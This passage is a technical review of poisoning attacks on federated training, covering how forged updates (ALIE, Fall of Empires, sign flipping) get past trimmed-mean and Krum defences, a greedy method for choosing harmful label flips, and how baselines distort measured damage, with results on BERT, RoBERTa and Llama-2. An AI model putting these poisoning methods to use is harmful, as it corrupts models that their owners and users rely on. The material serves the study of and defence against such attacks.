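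For the RoBERTa-large experiments, Egger and colleagues added a tailored trimmed-mean attack that does not use the common form. If the average over all clients is positive, each hostile client sends the ⌊βn⌋-th smallest honest value, where ⌊βn⌋ is the number of values that the server deletes at each end. If the average is negative, it sends the ⌊βn⌋-th largest. With twelve clients and three deletions at each end, each hostile client copies the third-smallest or third-largest honest value. Its update is then identical to one that an honest client sent, and it always pushes the result in the direction opposite to the average's sign.

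### The attacks on nine honest clients

The table compares the attacks using the example with honest values 1 to 9 and three hostile clients. It adds a second case in which every honest value is 4 lower, so the values run from −3 to 5. The spread stays the same, but the average falls from 5 to 1, as it might late in training. For each case, the table gives the value that all three hostile clients send and the resulting trimmed mean.

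| Attack | Sent (honest average 5) | Result | Sent (honest average 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | −5 | 3.5 | −1 | 0 |
| FOE, ε = 4 | −20 | 3.5 | −4 | −0.5 |
| ALIE, z = 0.43 | 6.11 | 5.56 | 2.11 | 1.56 |
| ALIE, z = 0.43, subtracted | 3.89 | 4.44 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| ALIE, optimised upwards | 9 or more | 6.5 | 5 or more | 2.5 |
| Tailored trimmed-mean attack | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

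When the honest average is 5, none of the three attacks reverses the update. Sign flipping shrinks the step by 30 percent, and FOE with a larger multiplier has the same effect, because the server deletes the hostile values in both cases. When the average is 1, sign flipping stops the parameter from moving, and FOE moves it backwards. ALIE with z = 0.43 shifts the result by 0.56 whether the average is 5 or 1, because its effect depends on the spread of the honest values and not on their average.

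ALIE's direction is also arbitrary, because it adds +σ to every parameter whether the honest average is positive or negative. In a model with millions of parameters, it will therefore push many of them the way they were already going. The server moves each parameter by the aggregate times a step size, so a result of 5.56 instead of 5 means a slightly larger step in the right direction. That may overshoot, but it doesn't sabotage the update the way a result of 3.5 does.

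The search for ω doesn't correct this, since it measures only distance. A result of 6.5 lies as far from 5 as a result of 3.5, and the search treats them as equally good. Results from Allouah and colleagues suggest that this blindness has consequences. In their MNIST experiment with the trimmed mean, accuracy was 27.5 percent under sign flipping but 70.0 under optimised FOE. Sign flipping is FOE with ω = 2. If the search included that value, it preferred updates that moved the aggregate at least as far in each round and yet did much less damage over the whole run. (The FOE figure varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points, but not by enough to explain a gap of this size.)

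The tailored attack does not lower the trimmed mean as far as possible. Lowering a hostile value can never raise a trimmed mean, so an attacker gets the lowest result by sending a value below the whole honest range. In the first case, that gives 3.5, while copying the third-smallest value gives 4. Imitating an honest client would help against a server that checks for suspicious updates, but the trimmed mean involves no such check.

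ALIE does better against the version of the trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues designed it for, which in this example averages the six values nearest to the median. With three hostile values of 6.11, the median is 6.06. The six nearest values are 5, 6, 7 and the three hostile ones, and their average is also 6.06. The same hostile update moves this version nearly twice as far as it moves the ordinary trimmed mean.

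### Why small offsets accumulate

A shift of 0.56 per round accumulates when its direction stays constant. Suppose the honest values vary because each client draws new examples every round. The average of nine such clients then has a random error of about 0.86 per round. These errors partly cancel, so over 100 rounds they add up to about 8.6, while the malicious shift adds up to 56. The honest updates eventually counteract the shift, but training then settles where the two balance, away from the optimum. With z = 0.43, they balance where the honest average equals −0.56, about a fifth of a standard deviation from zero. A large reversal is worse in this example because it drives the parameter away from the optimum whenever the honest average is closer to zero than 1.5. The average therefore hovers around that distance, nearly three times as far from zero as with the smaller shift.

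Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a whole class of defences cannot escape this problem. The class contains every method whose result would be the same if the server shuffled the clients' identities in each round, and it includes Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. For any such method, with enough clients, there is a training problem on which the expected remaining error is at least of the order

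δσ²/μ,

where δ is the hostile share, σ² is here the variance of the honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. Additional rounds do not help. The server sees a small bias in every round but cannot attribute it to anyone, because it doesn't remember who sent what.

Their remedy is momentum computed by the clients. Instead of its latest gradient g, each client sends a running average

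m(new) = (1 − β) · g + β · m(old).

With β = 0.9, this covers roughly the last ten gradients. Independent errors largely cancel over that span, so the honest clients' updates move closer together and a constant hostile offset, which does not cancel, becomes easier to distinguish. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved every robust rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tried, most clearly against ALIE and FOE. They used 5 hostile workers for ALIE but 11 for FOE, to strengthen the attack.

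Momentum removes only one kind of disagreement. Allouah and colleagues show that the expected variance among honest momentum vectors is at most

3 · (1 − β)/(1 + β) · (1 + 1/(n − b)) · σ² + 3G²,

where σ² is the variance from random sampling and G² is the same limit as before. With β = 0.9, the factor (1 − β)/(1 + β) is about 0.05, so most of the sampling noise disappears. The second term stays the same. Clients with different kinds of examples disagree in every round, and ALIE can keep hiding in that disagreement. Attackers can also adapt to the defence. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack that uses the momentum which the server broadcasts to get around centred clipping, and reports that it is effective against the trimmed mean as well.

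### When each attack does more harm

Across experiments, the answer depends on the server's rule, but the task also matters. The table gives models' highest accuracy, in percent, in the MNIST experiment of Egger and colleagues under optimised ALIE, optimised FOE and sign flipping. Plain averaging without an attack reached 91.0.

| What clients send | Rule | ALIE | FOE | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
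| Full gradients | Trimmed mean | 87.6 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| Full gradients | Krum | 75.7 | 23.9 | 50.0 |
| 64 numbers per step | Trimmed mean | 87.4 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| 64 numbers per step | Krum | 65.1 | 34.7 | 44.1 |

Reversal did far more damage than the offset in every row. Under the trimmed mean, FOE did barely more damage than sign flipping, so searching for ω added almost nothing. Under Krum with full gradients, the search increased the damage by 26 points, which fits Xie and colleagues' argument that Krum is most vulnerable to a reversed vector of the right length.

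ALIE's weakness here may come partly from the model. Egger and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which scores each of the ten digits and picks the highest. Adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change which is highest, and an offset with the same sign for every parameter does something close to that. Deeper networks don't have this protection. When Allouah and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, two of them hostile, ALIE did the most harm of the five attacks they tried. Their servers used mixing or bucketing before the robust rule, so the comparison doesn't show what ALIE would have done to the trimmed mean alone. The result does fit the earlier observation by Baruch and colleagues that workers disagree more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which gives ALIE a larger σ.

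In the RoBERTa-large experiments, the attacker forges a single number, the step along that round's random direction. Reversing that direction would change the sign of every honest number but leave their standard deviation the same. ALIE's offset of +zσ therefore pushes the model along a different random direction each round, and over thousands of rounds these pushes largely cancel. FOE and sign flipping depend on the sign of the honest average, so they work against learning whichever direction is drawn. ALIE should therefore be the mildest of the three in this setting. The MNIST results are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, since ALIE was just as mild under the trimmed mean when clients sent full gradients.

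## Attacks that change only the labels, and their effect as training proceeds

Label flipping changes only the labels a client trains on, whereas ALIE, Fall of Empires and sign flipping forge the update. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, give examples of who could flip labels: an employee of a data supplier who can edit labels but not the data, a group of crowd workers, or an intruder who has tampered with an annotation tool.

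### The variants

Suppose a task has C classes, numbered from 0 to C − 1, and a hostile client holds an example labeled l. The variants differ in which label replaces l.

| Variant | New label | With two classes | With three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mapping | C − 1 − l | swaps the classes | swaps 0 and 2, leaves 1 alone |
| Shift by one | l + 1, with the last class becoming 0 | swaps the classes | changes every label |
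| Random | any wrong class, with equal probability | swaps the classes | changes every label, half to each wrong class |
| Single target | one class t for all examples | changes only the other class | changes two classes, leaves t alone |
| Optimised | whichever label obstructs training most | swaps the labels of selected examples | depends on the example |

With two classes, the first three variants are the same attack, because each example has only one possible wrong label. A hostile client that flips all its SST-2 labels marks every positive review as negative and vice versa. The single-target variant still differs. If the target is "negative", the negative reviews keep their correct labels, and the client's data trains the model to label every review negative.

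With three classes, the fixed mapping sends class 1 to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the middle class keeps its labels. The same happens with any odd number of classes. If an SNLI file numbers its classes in the order "follows", "neither", "contradicts", the hostile client swaps "follows" and "contradicts" but still trains on correct labels for "neither". If another file puts a different class in the middle, that class keeps its labels instead. Two papers that report "label flipping" on a three-class task may therefore have run different attacks. TREC has six classes, so the fixed mapping changes all of them.

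"Random" is also ambiguous. An experimenter can draw the new label from only the wrong classes, which changes every selected label, or from all C classes, which leaves an average of one in C unchanged. Redrawing 40 percent of the labels from both classes of a two-class task therefore makes only about 20 percent of all labels wrong.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, use two models of random errors, in both of which a label is wrong with probability ε. In single-flip noise, every error in a given class goes to the same wrong class. In uniform noise, each of the C − 1 wrong classes receives ε/(C − 1). The same ε can be far harder to overcome with single-flip noise, because the correct label remains the most common one in its class only while ε is below one half. With uniform noise, it remains the most common while ε is below (C − 1)/C, which is 75 percent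 for four classes and 83 percent for TREC's six. If three of twelve clients hold a quarter of the data and apply the fixed mapping to a task with an even number of classes, the training data as a whole has single-flip noise of 25 percent.

### Why a flipped label is weaker than a forged update

For the layer that scores the classes, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi write the gradient that one example contributes to the weights of class j as

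(p(j) − T(j)) · x,

where x is the vector that enters the layer, p(j) is the probability that the model gives to class j, and T(j) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Only T depends on the label. An attacker who can change nothing else has C options for each example, which makes at most Cᵐ different updates from m examples. With 16 film reviews and two classes, that is 65,536 possible updates, whereas a forger can send any vector at all. The factor p(j) − T(j) also lies between −1 and 1, so a label flipper cannot produce a huge value like the −23 that took over the average of four clients.

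Unlike sign flipping, label flipping can change the gradient's length as well as reverse its direction, as the two-class case shows. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the gradient for that class's weights, a correct label contributes −(1 − p) · x and a flipped label contributes p · x. These have opposite directions, but their lengths are equal only when the model is undecided (p = 0.5). When p = 0.95, the flipped-label gradient is 19 times as long as the correct-label gradient.

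Under plain averaging, this does less harm than one might expect. Suppose a share δ of the labels is wrong and the model cannot tell which. The average gradient is then

−(1 − δ)(1 − p) · x + δp · x = [p − (1 − δ)] · x,

which is zero when p = 1 − δ. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the model's confidence in the correct class stops rising at 75 percent. It still picks the correct class, so accuracy need not fall at all. Sign flipping by a quarter of the clients instead halves every step, whatever the model's confidence.

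The calculation holds only while wrong labels are a minority among similar examples, and uneven data can make them the majority. With α = 0.1, a couple of clients may hold most of a class. Suppose three quarters of the clients are honest, but the three hostile ones hold 60 percent of the negative reviews and flip all their labels. The model's confidence in the correct answer then settles at 40 percent on negative reviews, so it misclassifies them.

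The damage also depends on how the server combines updates. In the MNIST experiment of Allouah and colleagues, mixing the updates before taking the trimmed mean removed nearly all the damage from label flipping, which suggests that the damage came mostly from how the trimmed mean handled uneven updates.

### Choosing which labels to flip

The fixed mapping and the shift do not depend on what the model has already learned. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi looked for the label flips that do the most harm at each moment of training. In their setting, the attacker controls a fraction k of the examples in a batch, which they call its write access. It can change at most a fraction b of the labels it controls, so it can flip at most a fraction ρ = k · b of the labels in the batch.

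Such an attacker would like the final model's error to be as high as possible, but finding the best flips for that goal means searching all combinations over all future rounds. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi substitute a goal for a single round. The attacker picks the labels that minimise the inner product

⟨Δ, g⟩,

where g is the gradient from the poisoned batch and Δ is the gradient that the clean batch would have given. Fall of Empires aims to make a similar inner product negative. (In a second version, Δ points from the current parameters to a set of parameters that the attacker has chosen in advance, and the flips steer the model there.)

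Substituting the gradient formula above turns this into a sum with a separate term for each example. Giving an example the label c lowers the inner product by ⟨Δ(c), x⟩/N, where Δ(c) is the part of Δ that belongs to class c. The attacker can therefore proceed greedily:

1. For every example it controls, compute ⟨Δ(c), x⟩ for each class and note the class with the largest value.
2. Compute the gain, which is that value minus the value for the true class.
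3. Flip the examples with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out.

The server moves the weights in the direction −Δ, so ⟨Δ(c), x⟩ is largest for the class c whose score on x would fall most in an honest training step. The attacker labels each selected example x with that class.

Here is a case with three classes and a batch of 20 examples. The attacker controls four examples (k = 0.2) and may flip the labels of two of them (b = 0.5). The middle columns give ⟨Δ(c), x⟩.

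| Example | True class | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Best label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 or 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker flips examples 1 and 3, for a total gain of 1.9. The fixed mapping would flip three labels, leaving example 2 alone, and gain only 1.7 because its change to example 4 helps the training.

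El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that the greedy rule is optimal for the one-round goal when the model is a single layer of class scores and the server takes a plain average. The proof works because the examples contribute separately and only the budget connects them. It does not cover a whole run, where choosing the best attack in each round may not do the most harm overall.

Even when the product k · b is the same, the damage depends on how k and b are balanced. On a task with only the digits 0 and 1, wider write access (higher k) generally hurt accuracy more than flipping a larger share of a small set (higher b). In a batch of 64 with a budget of about 10 percent, an attacker with k = 0.2 and b = 0.5 flips 6 of 12 examples, while one with k = 0.5 and b = 0.2 flips 6 chosen from 32. An annotator who mislabels all of their own examples may therefore do less harm than an intruder who can flip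 a few labels chosen from everyone's work.

In their main experiments, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi trained a logistic regression and a two-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the data split evenly. Flipping chosen labels generally lowered accuracy more than flipping the same number at random, and even small budgets lowered it visibly. The attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, where its damage was close to that of ALIE.

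That last comparison is less informative than it looks. The trimmed mean removed 10 percent of the values at each end, but the attacker's share went up to 45 percent, so the server trimmed too little to cap the damage once that share passed 10 percent. The comparison also used an unusual version of ALIE, which shifted each parameter three standard deviations from the honest average, in the direction opposite to the average's sign. The original formula allows only a much smaller shift and doesn't aim it against the average. The budgets don't quite match either, because a label budget of 20 percent can be spread over 40 percent of the data, whereas ALIE at 20 percent controls 20 percent of the clients.

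El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also report that the attack is hard to detect from the length of the updates, because the hostile gradients were on average only 0.04 to 2.8 percent longer than the honest ones. This result may not carry over to a pretrained encoder. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over ten classes produces gradients of nearly equal length whatever the label. A model that is already 95 percent sure of the right answer produces much longer gradients for wrong labels (the factor of 19 above), so a rule that flags outliers could detect them.

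The attacker in these experiments also sees the current model and the gradients, and it chooses new flips in every round. An employee who edits a database once cannot do that. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without this access could train its own model on the data it controls and use that model to choose flips, probably with less effect. Their models are small and their data are images, so the results show that the choice of flips matters but give no estimate of the damage to a language model.

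### When flipped labels improve accuracy

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found the opposite when they trained an image network with ten workers, four of them hostile. In their label-flipping attack, the hostile workers replaced each label l with 9 − l on CIFAR-10 and with 99 − l on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The server kept a running sum of each worker's gradients and excluded workers whose sums drifted too far from the rest.

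The aggregation rule excluded none of the four workers that flipped labels, so it in effect averaged the gradients of all ten workers. Accuracy still reached 92.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 69.4 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.7 and 68.0 percent when training used only the honest workers' gradients. When the four hostile workers instead flipped the signs of their gradients, plain averaging gave 81.4 and 38.3 percent.

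Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They compare flipped labels to label smoothing, a common technique that replaces each label with a mixture of the correct class and a little of every other class, so that the model does not become overconfident. The comparison is loose because flipping produces a much cruder mixture. When four workers in ten use the fixed mapping, an image of class 3 is labelled 3 in 60 percent of cases and 6 in the other 40. But 60 percent is still a majority, and the calculation in the two-class case suggests that this is enough to keep the predictions right.

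The gain from flipped labels is only about half a point when compared with the sign-flipping and ALIE runs in which the server caught all the hostile workers. Those runs also trained on honest gradients alone, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 91.8 to 92.1 percent. In addition, the baseline used six workers and the attacked run used ten. It is therefore safer to conclude that the flips did no harm than that they improved accuracy.

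Other rules did much worse under the same label flips. On CIFAR-10, Krum reached 83.2 percent accuracy and the median reached 31.9 percent. The median stayed between 21 and 32 percent under every attack in the comparison, even when the hostile workers only sent outdated gradients, so the rule itself probably causes much of the loss. Zeno, which tests each update on a few examples before accepting it, also failed to separate the flippers from the honest workers, and it reached 91.7 percent.

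### Three phases of learning from wrong labels

So far the argument has assumed that the model cannot tell a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled one. A large model that sees the same examples many times can learn them one by one, wrong labels included. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied when this happens. They fine-tuned BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, and they randomly changed between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the real names that it finds. They describe three phases:

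- **Fitting.** The model picks up the simple patterns that explain most of the data. F1 rises quickly on both the training data and the validation data (examples kept out of training).
- **Settling.** Both curves level off. The model ignores the wrong labels and goes on predicting the correct ones for those examples.
- **Memorisation.** The model learns the mislabelled examples individually. F1 rises on the noisy training data and falls on the validation data.

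In the settling phase, 30 percent noise lowered validation F1 by only 0.9 percent. After four epochs (full passes over the data), Tänzer and colleagues could also detect the wrong labels by splitting the examples into two groups according to their training error. This detector had an F1 of 94 at 10 percent noise and 98 at 50 percent.

Pretraining seems to be responsible for the settling phase, since a BERT model that started from random parameters had none and fitted the wrong labels steadily. RoBERTa went through the same three phases as pretrained BERT and resisted the noise even better. A pretrained image network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, however, began to memorise wrong labels at once, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the image experiments to language models.

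These phases explain why the same noise can look harmless or severe depending on when training stops. During fitting, a noisy run may trail a clean one only because it learns more slowly, and the gap can disappear later. During settling, the two runs are close. Once memorisation begins, the gap grows with every further pass. More noise also shortens the settling phase, so choosing when to stop takes more care as the attack gets bigger.

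A server can often find a good stopping point without any clean data. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on AG-News, a dataset of news items in four classes, and stopped when accuracy on an equally noisy validation set was highest. Even with 70 percent uniform noise, accuracy on clean test data was only about 10 percent lower than without noise. With that much noise, 30 percent of the labels are right and each wrong class accounts for about 23 percent, so the correct label is still the most common. When training continued past the best stopping point, BERT memorised the wrong labels and accuracy fell sharply.

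These studies measure training in passes over the data, not federated rounds. Memorising individual examples should take far longer with the one-number updates of Egger and colleagues than with ordinary gradients, and we cannot tell from the figure of 20,000 rounds which phase a run has reached.

BERT's low sensitivity to individual examples also makes it poor at learning rare classes. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences that contained a certain class, BERT needed at least 25 examples before it began to predict that class, and about 100 before performance levelled off. An attacker could therefore keep a model from predicting a rare class by mislabelling most of its examples, which would take very few flips and hardly change overall accuracy.

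### Errors that follow a pattern

Random label errors follow no pattern, so the model can fit them only by memorising them. Real mistakes often share a cause, and when they result from a rule, BERT learns the resulting pattern as readily as a correct one. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Yorùbá and Hausa news headlines labelled by simple rules, such as giving the label "Africa" to texts that named an African country or capital. About 33 percent of the Yorùbá labels and 50 percent of the Hausa labels were wrong. On the Hausa data, accuracy fell by up to 35 percent compared with training on correct labels, much more than with 70 percent uniform noise on AG-News. The two Nigerian datasets are also small, with 1,340 and 2,045 training examples against 108,000 for AG-News, so the kind of noise may not account for the whole difference.

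Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, removed that complication by using the same 5,885 sentences throughout. They collected six sets of real labels for the names in these sentences, from experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and a language model. For each set they made a simulated counterpart, in which the same classes are confused equally often but the errors fall at random. They then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa-large, for ten epochs on each set. The model reached an F1 of 94.0 with clean labels.

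| Source of the labels | Wrong labels (%) | F1 with real errors | F1 with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, correct answer used if anyone gave it | 15.3 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Matching against knowledge bases | 31.3 | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6 | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Hand-written rules and older models | 40.4 | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 |

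Real errors did more harm in five of the six cases. The expert labels are the most striking, since 5.5 percent of real errors cost 4.2 points while a similar amount of simulated error cost almost nothing. (The simulated sets contain slightly more wrong labels than the real ones, which makes the comparison conservative.)

When Merdjanovska and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs, the model trained with simulated errors at first matched the correct labels better than the noisy ones, as in the settling phase. With real errors, the model fitted the noisy labels better from the beginning. Stopping at the best epoch, which they identified by checking the clean test data after each one, gained at most 1.1 points. Early stopping therefore protects a server well against random errors but hardly at all against patterned ones.

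Even the simulated errors lowered performance by about 20 to 31 points at noise levels near 40 percent, much more than the 0.9 percent drop that Tänzer and colleagues found at 30 percent noise. One likely reason is that many of these errors are of the same kind. In the majority-vote and knowledge-base labels, more than 60 percent of the errors are names labeled as ordinary text. This is close to a single-target flip, and such errors reinforce each other. Merdjanovska and colleagues confirm that uniform noise, which spreads errors over all classes, was easier for the model to handle.

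### Flips chosen to do harm

None of the people or programs that produced these labels was trying to damage a model. An attacker can do more damage with the same number of wrong labels, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model sorts reviews into many groups and gives every review in a group that group's most common label. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong at random, the correct label is still the most common in every large group, and accuracy does not fall. An attacker who concentrates the same number of flips on certain groups needs to flip only slightly more than half of the labels in each, and so can make the model mislabel almost 20 percent of the reviews. A test with random flips therefore cannot rule out this much damage from an attack at the same noise level.

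Measurements on language models show a smaller difference, but in the same direction. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which GPT-2, an early text-generating model, learned to classify 10,000 Yelp reviews as positive or negative. With clean labels, its accuracy was 91.3 percent. Flipping 40 percent of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 9.0 points, to 82.3 percent, and flipping the labels of the most influential examples lowered it by 15.8 points, to 75.5 percent. Typing errors in 40 percent of the reviews lowered it by less than half a point.

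*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the RoBERTa-large case. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller version, for three epochs on 20,000 IMDB film reviews. To choose which labels to flip, they first trained the model on clean labels and picked the reviews to which its error was most sensitive. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five repetitions, and the drop in accuracy from training on clean labels, in percentage points.

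| Labels flipped | Best accuracy during training | Loss | Accuracy at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | – | 91.1 | – |
| 10% | 90.5 | 0.7 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 88.3 | 2.9 | 86.1 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 86.8 | 4.4 | 83.6 | 7.5 |
| 35% | 82.7 | 8.5 | 80.5 | 10.6 |
| 40% | 77.9 | 13.3 | 77.2 | 13.9 |

When 25 or 30 percent of the labels are changed, the accuracy loss at the end of training is about 1.7 times the loss at the model's best point, so an attack looks considerably stronger if a paper reports the final figure. At 40 percent the two losses are nearly equal. Stopping early no longer helps, because the model never reaches high accuracy in the first place.

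The loss at 10 percent is far below the 20 points of the simplified case. Bal and colleagues chose sensitive reviews one at a time and did not look for groups of similar reviews whose majority label they could reverse. They also fixed the flips before training, whereas the attacker in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's work adapts them in every round. Bal and colleagues' figures are therefore evidence about only one way of choosing flips, and a more damaging way may exist.

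Chance also has a large effect on accuracy at high noise levels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Llama-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 94.1 percent on the Yelp task with clean labels, 95.1 with 30 percent of the labels flipped and 85.1 with 40 percent. The apparent improvement at 30 percent is about the size expected by chance with 1,000 test reviews. Three further runs at 40 percent, which differed only in the random seed that sets things like the order of the examples, ended at 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent. The model in the third run may have stopped giving usable answers, because the test counts any answer other than the correct word as wrong, and Llama-2 scored only 1.1 percent on it before fine-tuning. This is a simpler explanation for accuracy far below 50 percent on a two-class task than the model having learned the labels backwards.

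## What counts as a clean baseline

The accuracy losses described so far are not all measured against the same baseline. Bal and colleagues trained the same model on the same reviews with correct labels, so only the labels differed. Allen-Zhu and colleagues compared their attacked runs with runs that used only the honest workers' gradients, while Allouah and colleagues reported the accuracy of plain averaging with every client honest. All three are reasonable baselines, but the same attack can look mild or serious depending on which one a paper uses.

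### Five candidates

Suppose a server applies the trimmed mean to updates from twelve clients, three of them hostile, and the resulting model classifies 77 percent of test examples correctly. The table lists five possible baselines. The accuracies are invented.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Gap | What the gap contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same defence, only the nine honest clients | 82 | 5 | harm from the hostile updates |
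| Same defence, all twelve clients honest | 83 | 6 | that harm, plus the loss of three clients' honest data |
| Plain averaging, all twelve clients honest | 84 | 7 | both of these, plus the cost of the defence |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on one machine with all the data | 86 | 9 | all three, plus the cost of federated training |
| Pretrained model before fine-tuning | 50 | −27 | the benefit of fine-tuning that survives the attack |

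The first three rows fit into one equation. Let P(12) be the accuracy of plain averaging with twelve honest clients, D(12) and D(9) the accuracy of the defence with twelve and with nine honest clients, and A the accuracy under attack. Then

P(12) − A = [P(12) − D(12)] + [D(12) − D(9)] + [D(9) − A].

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to the defence, the second is the loss from not having the hostile clients' honest data, and the third is the loss from the hostile updates. With the invented numbers, 7 = 1 + 1 + 5. The equation always holds because the middle terms cancel. Any bracket can be negative, as when the labels that Allen-Zhu and colleagues flipped seemed to raise accuracy.

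Whether to count lost data as damage depends on who the attacker is. If someone hijacks the computers of three hospitals, the model loses what it would have learned from those hospitals' records, so D(12) is the right baseline. If the attacker registers three fake accounts, no honest data is lost, and D(9) is fairer. Theoretical work usually takes the second approach. Egger and colleagues, for example, define the goal of training under attack as minimising the average error of the honest clients, so their convergence guarantees don't account for what the hostile clients might have contributed. Their MNIST experiments, however, use plain averaging with all clients honest as the baseline.

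### What the missing data costs

The fine-tuning experiments of Egger and colleagues split 512 training examples among twelve clients, an average of about 43 each. A hostile client that forges its update contributes nothing from its own data, so three such clients remove about 128 examples from training, in addition to any harm their forged updates do.

Gao and colleagues measured accuracy with 16 examples per class and with full training sets, which allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by training on fewer examples. If accuracy rose by the same amount with every doubling of the data between those two sizes, going from 512 examples to 384 would lower it by about 0.1 points on SST-2, 0.5 on SNLI and 0.9 on TREC. The SNLI figure is probably too low, because a model usually learns more from the first few hundred examples than from later ones. The two measurements also used different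 fine-tuning methods, so these figures only indicate the order of magnitude.

The estimate assumes that the missing examples are representative of the rest, which may not be true when the data is uneven. When a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1 divides a class among twelve clients, three clients picked at random hold more than half of it about 3 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent when α = 0.1. In a task with six classes, like TREC, the three hostile clients would hold more than half of at least one class in roughly three out of four runs at α = 0.1. Losing most of a class can lower accuracy far more than losing a random quarter of the data.

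In such cases, the first two brackets also depend on the order of the comparisons. In the earlier rare-class example, the trimmed mean deletes the updates of the only three clients that hold the class. If the server switches on the defence first, the loss of the rare class is attributed to the defence, and removing the three clients afterwards changes nothing. Removing the clients first attributes the same loss to the missing data, and the defence then appears to cause none. The third bracket is the same in either order, which is a good reason to report it separately.

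"The same defence" also needs a definition when there are fewer clients. A trimmed mean that deletes three values at each end averages six of twelve values but only three of nine. One that deletes a quarter of the values at each end, rounded down, averages five of nine. An average of three values is noisier than an average of six, so always deleting three at each end could make D(9) too low and understate the harm.

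### A baseline that mixes all three

Egger and colleagues compare every attack in their MNIST experiment with unattacked plain averaging, which reached 91.0 percent accuracy. In the attacked runs, ten of the forty clients were hostile, and they held about 15,000 of the 60,000 training images. When clients sent full gradients and the server used the trimmed mean, accuracy under label flipping was 80.8 percent. The 10.2-point gap therefore includes accuracy lost to trimming and to the loss of those 15,000 images, as well as the harm from the flipped labels.

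Of the attacks on the same rule, ALIE was the mildest, leaving accuracy at 87.6 percent, 3.4 points below the baseline. Unless ALIE improved the model, the defence and the missing data together account for at most 3.4 points of each gap. The attacks themselves then caused at least 6.8 of the 10.2 points lost under label flipping and at least 45.9 of the 49.3 points lost under FOE.

The missing images probably account for little of this. When the server mixed the updates before trimming, accuracy under ALIE was 90.6 percent, so all three parts together came to only 0.4 points. MNIST has so many images that a simple classifier is almost as accurate when trained on three quarters of them.

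For Krum, the choice of baseline matters much more. Its smallest drop left accuracy at 75.7 percent, 15.3 points below the baseline, while label flipping left it at 55.9 percent, 35.1 points below. The flipped labels could therefore account for anywhere from about 20 points, the difference between the two results, to 35. Karimireddy and colleagues found that Krum lost about 9 points on uneven MNIST data with no attacker, so it is plausible that the defence itself caused a large loss here too.

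The baseline of 91.0 percent comes from full gradients, so it also differs from runs in which clients send only 64 numbers per step. Egger and colleagues found that this compression barely reduces accuracy with 64 numbers but reduces it substantially with one. They could have measured the accuracy lost to the defence separately by adding one run per rule in which all forty clients are honest and the server still trims. The same run could be used for every attack.

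The fine-tuning experiments raise the same problem. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization*, an earlier version of the work by Egger and colleagues, Neto, Bakshi and colleagues (2024) state that their unattacked runs on RoBERTa-large had neither hostile clients nor robust aggregation, so their baseline is plain averaging. The "No Attack" results of Egger and colleagues probably use the same kind of baseline, because they set the share that the trimmed mean deletes to the share of hostile clients. When that share is zero, the trimmed mean deletes nothing and becomes the plain mean. If so, their accuracy gaps on RoBERTa-large also include the effects of the defence and the loss of data, and they overstate the harm from hostile updates unless one of those effects happened to help.

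### Why centralised fine-tuning is a poor baseline

Centralised fine-tuning trains one model on all the data in one place. The difference in accuracy between that model and one from an unattacked federated run is due to federated training, not to an attack.

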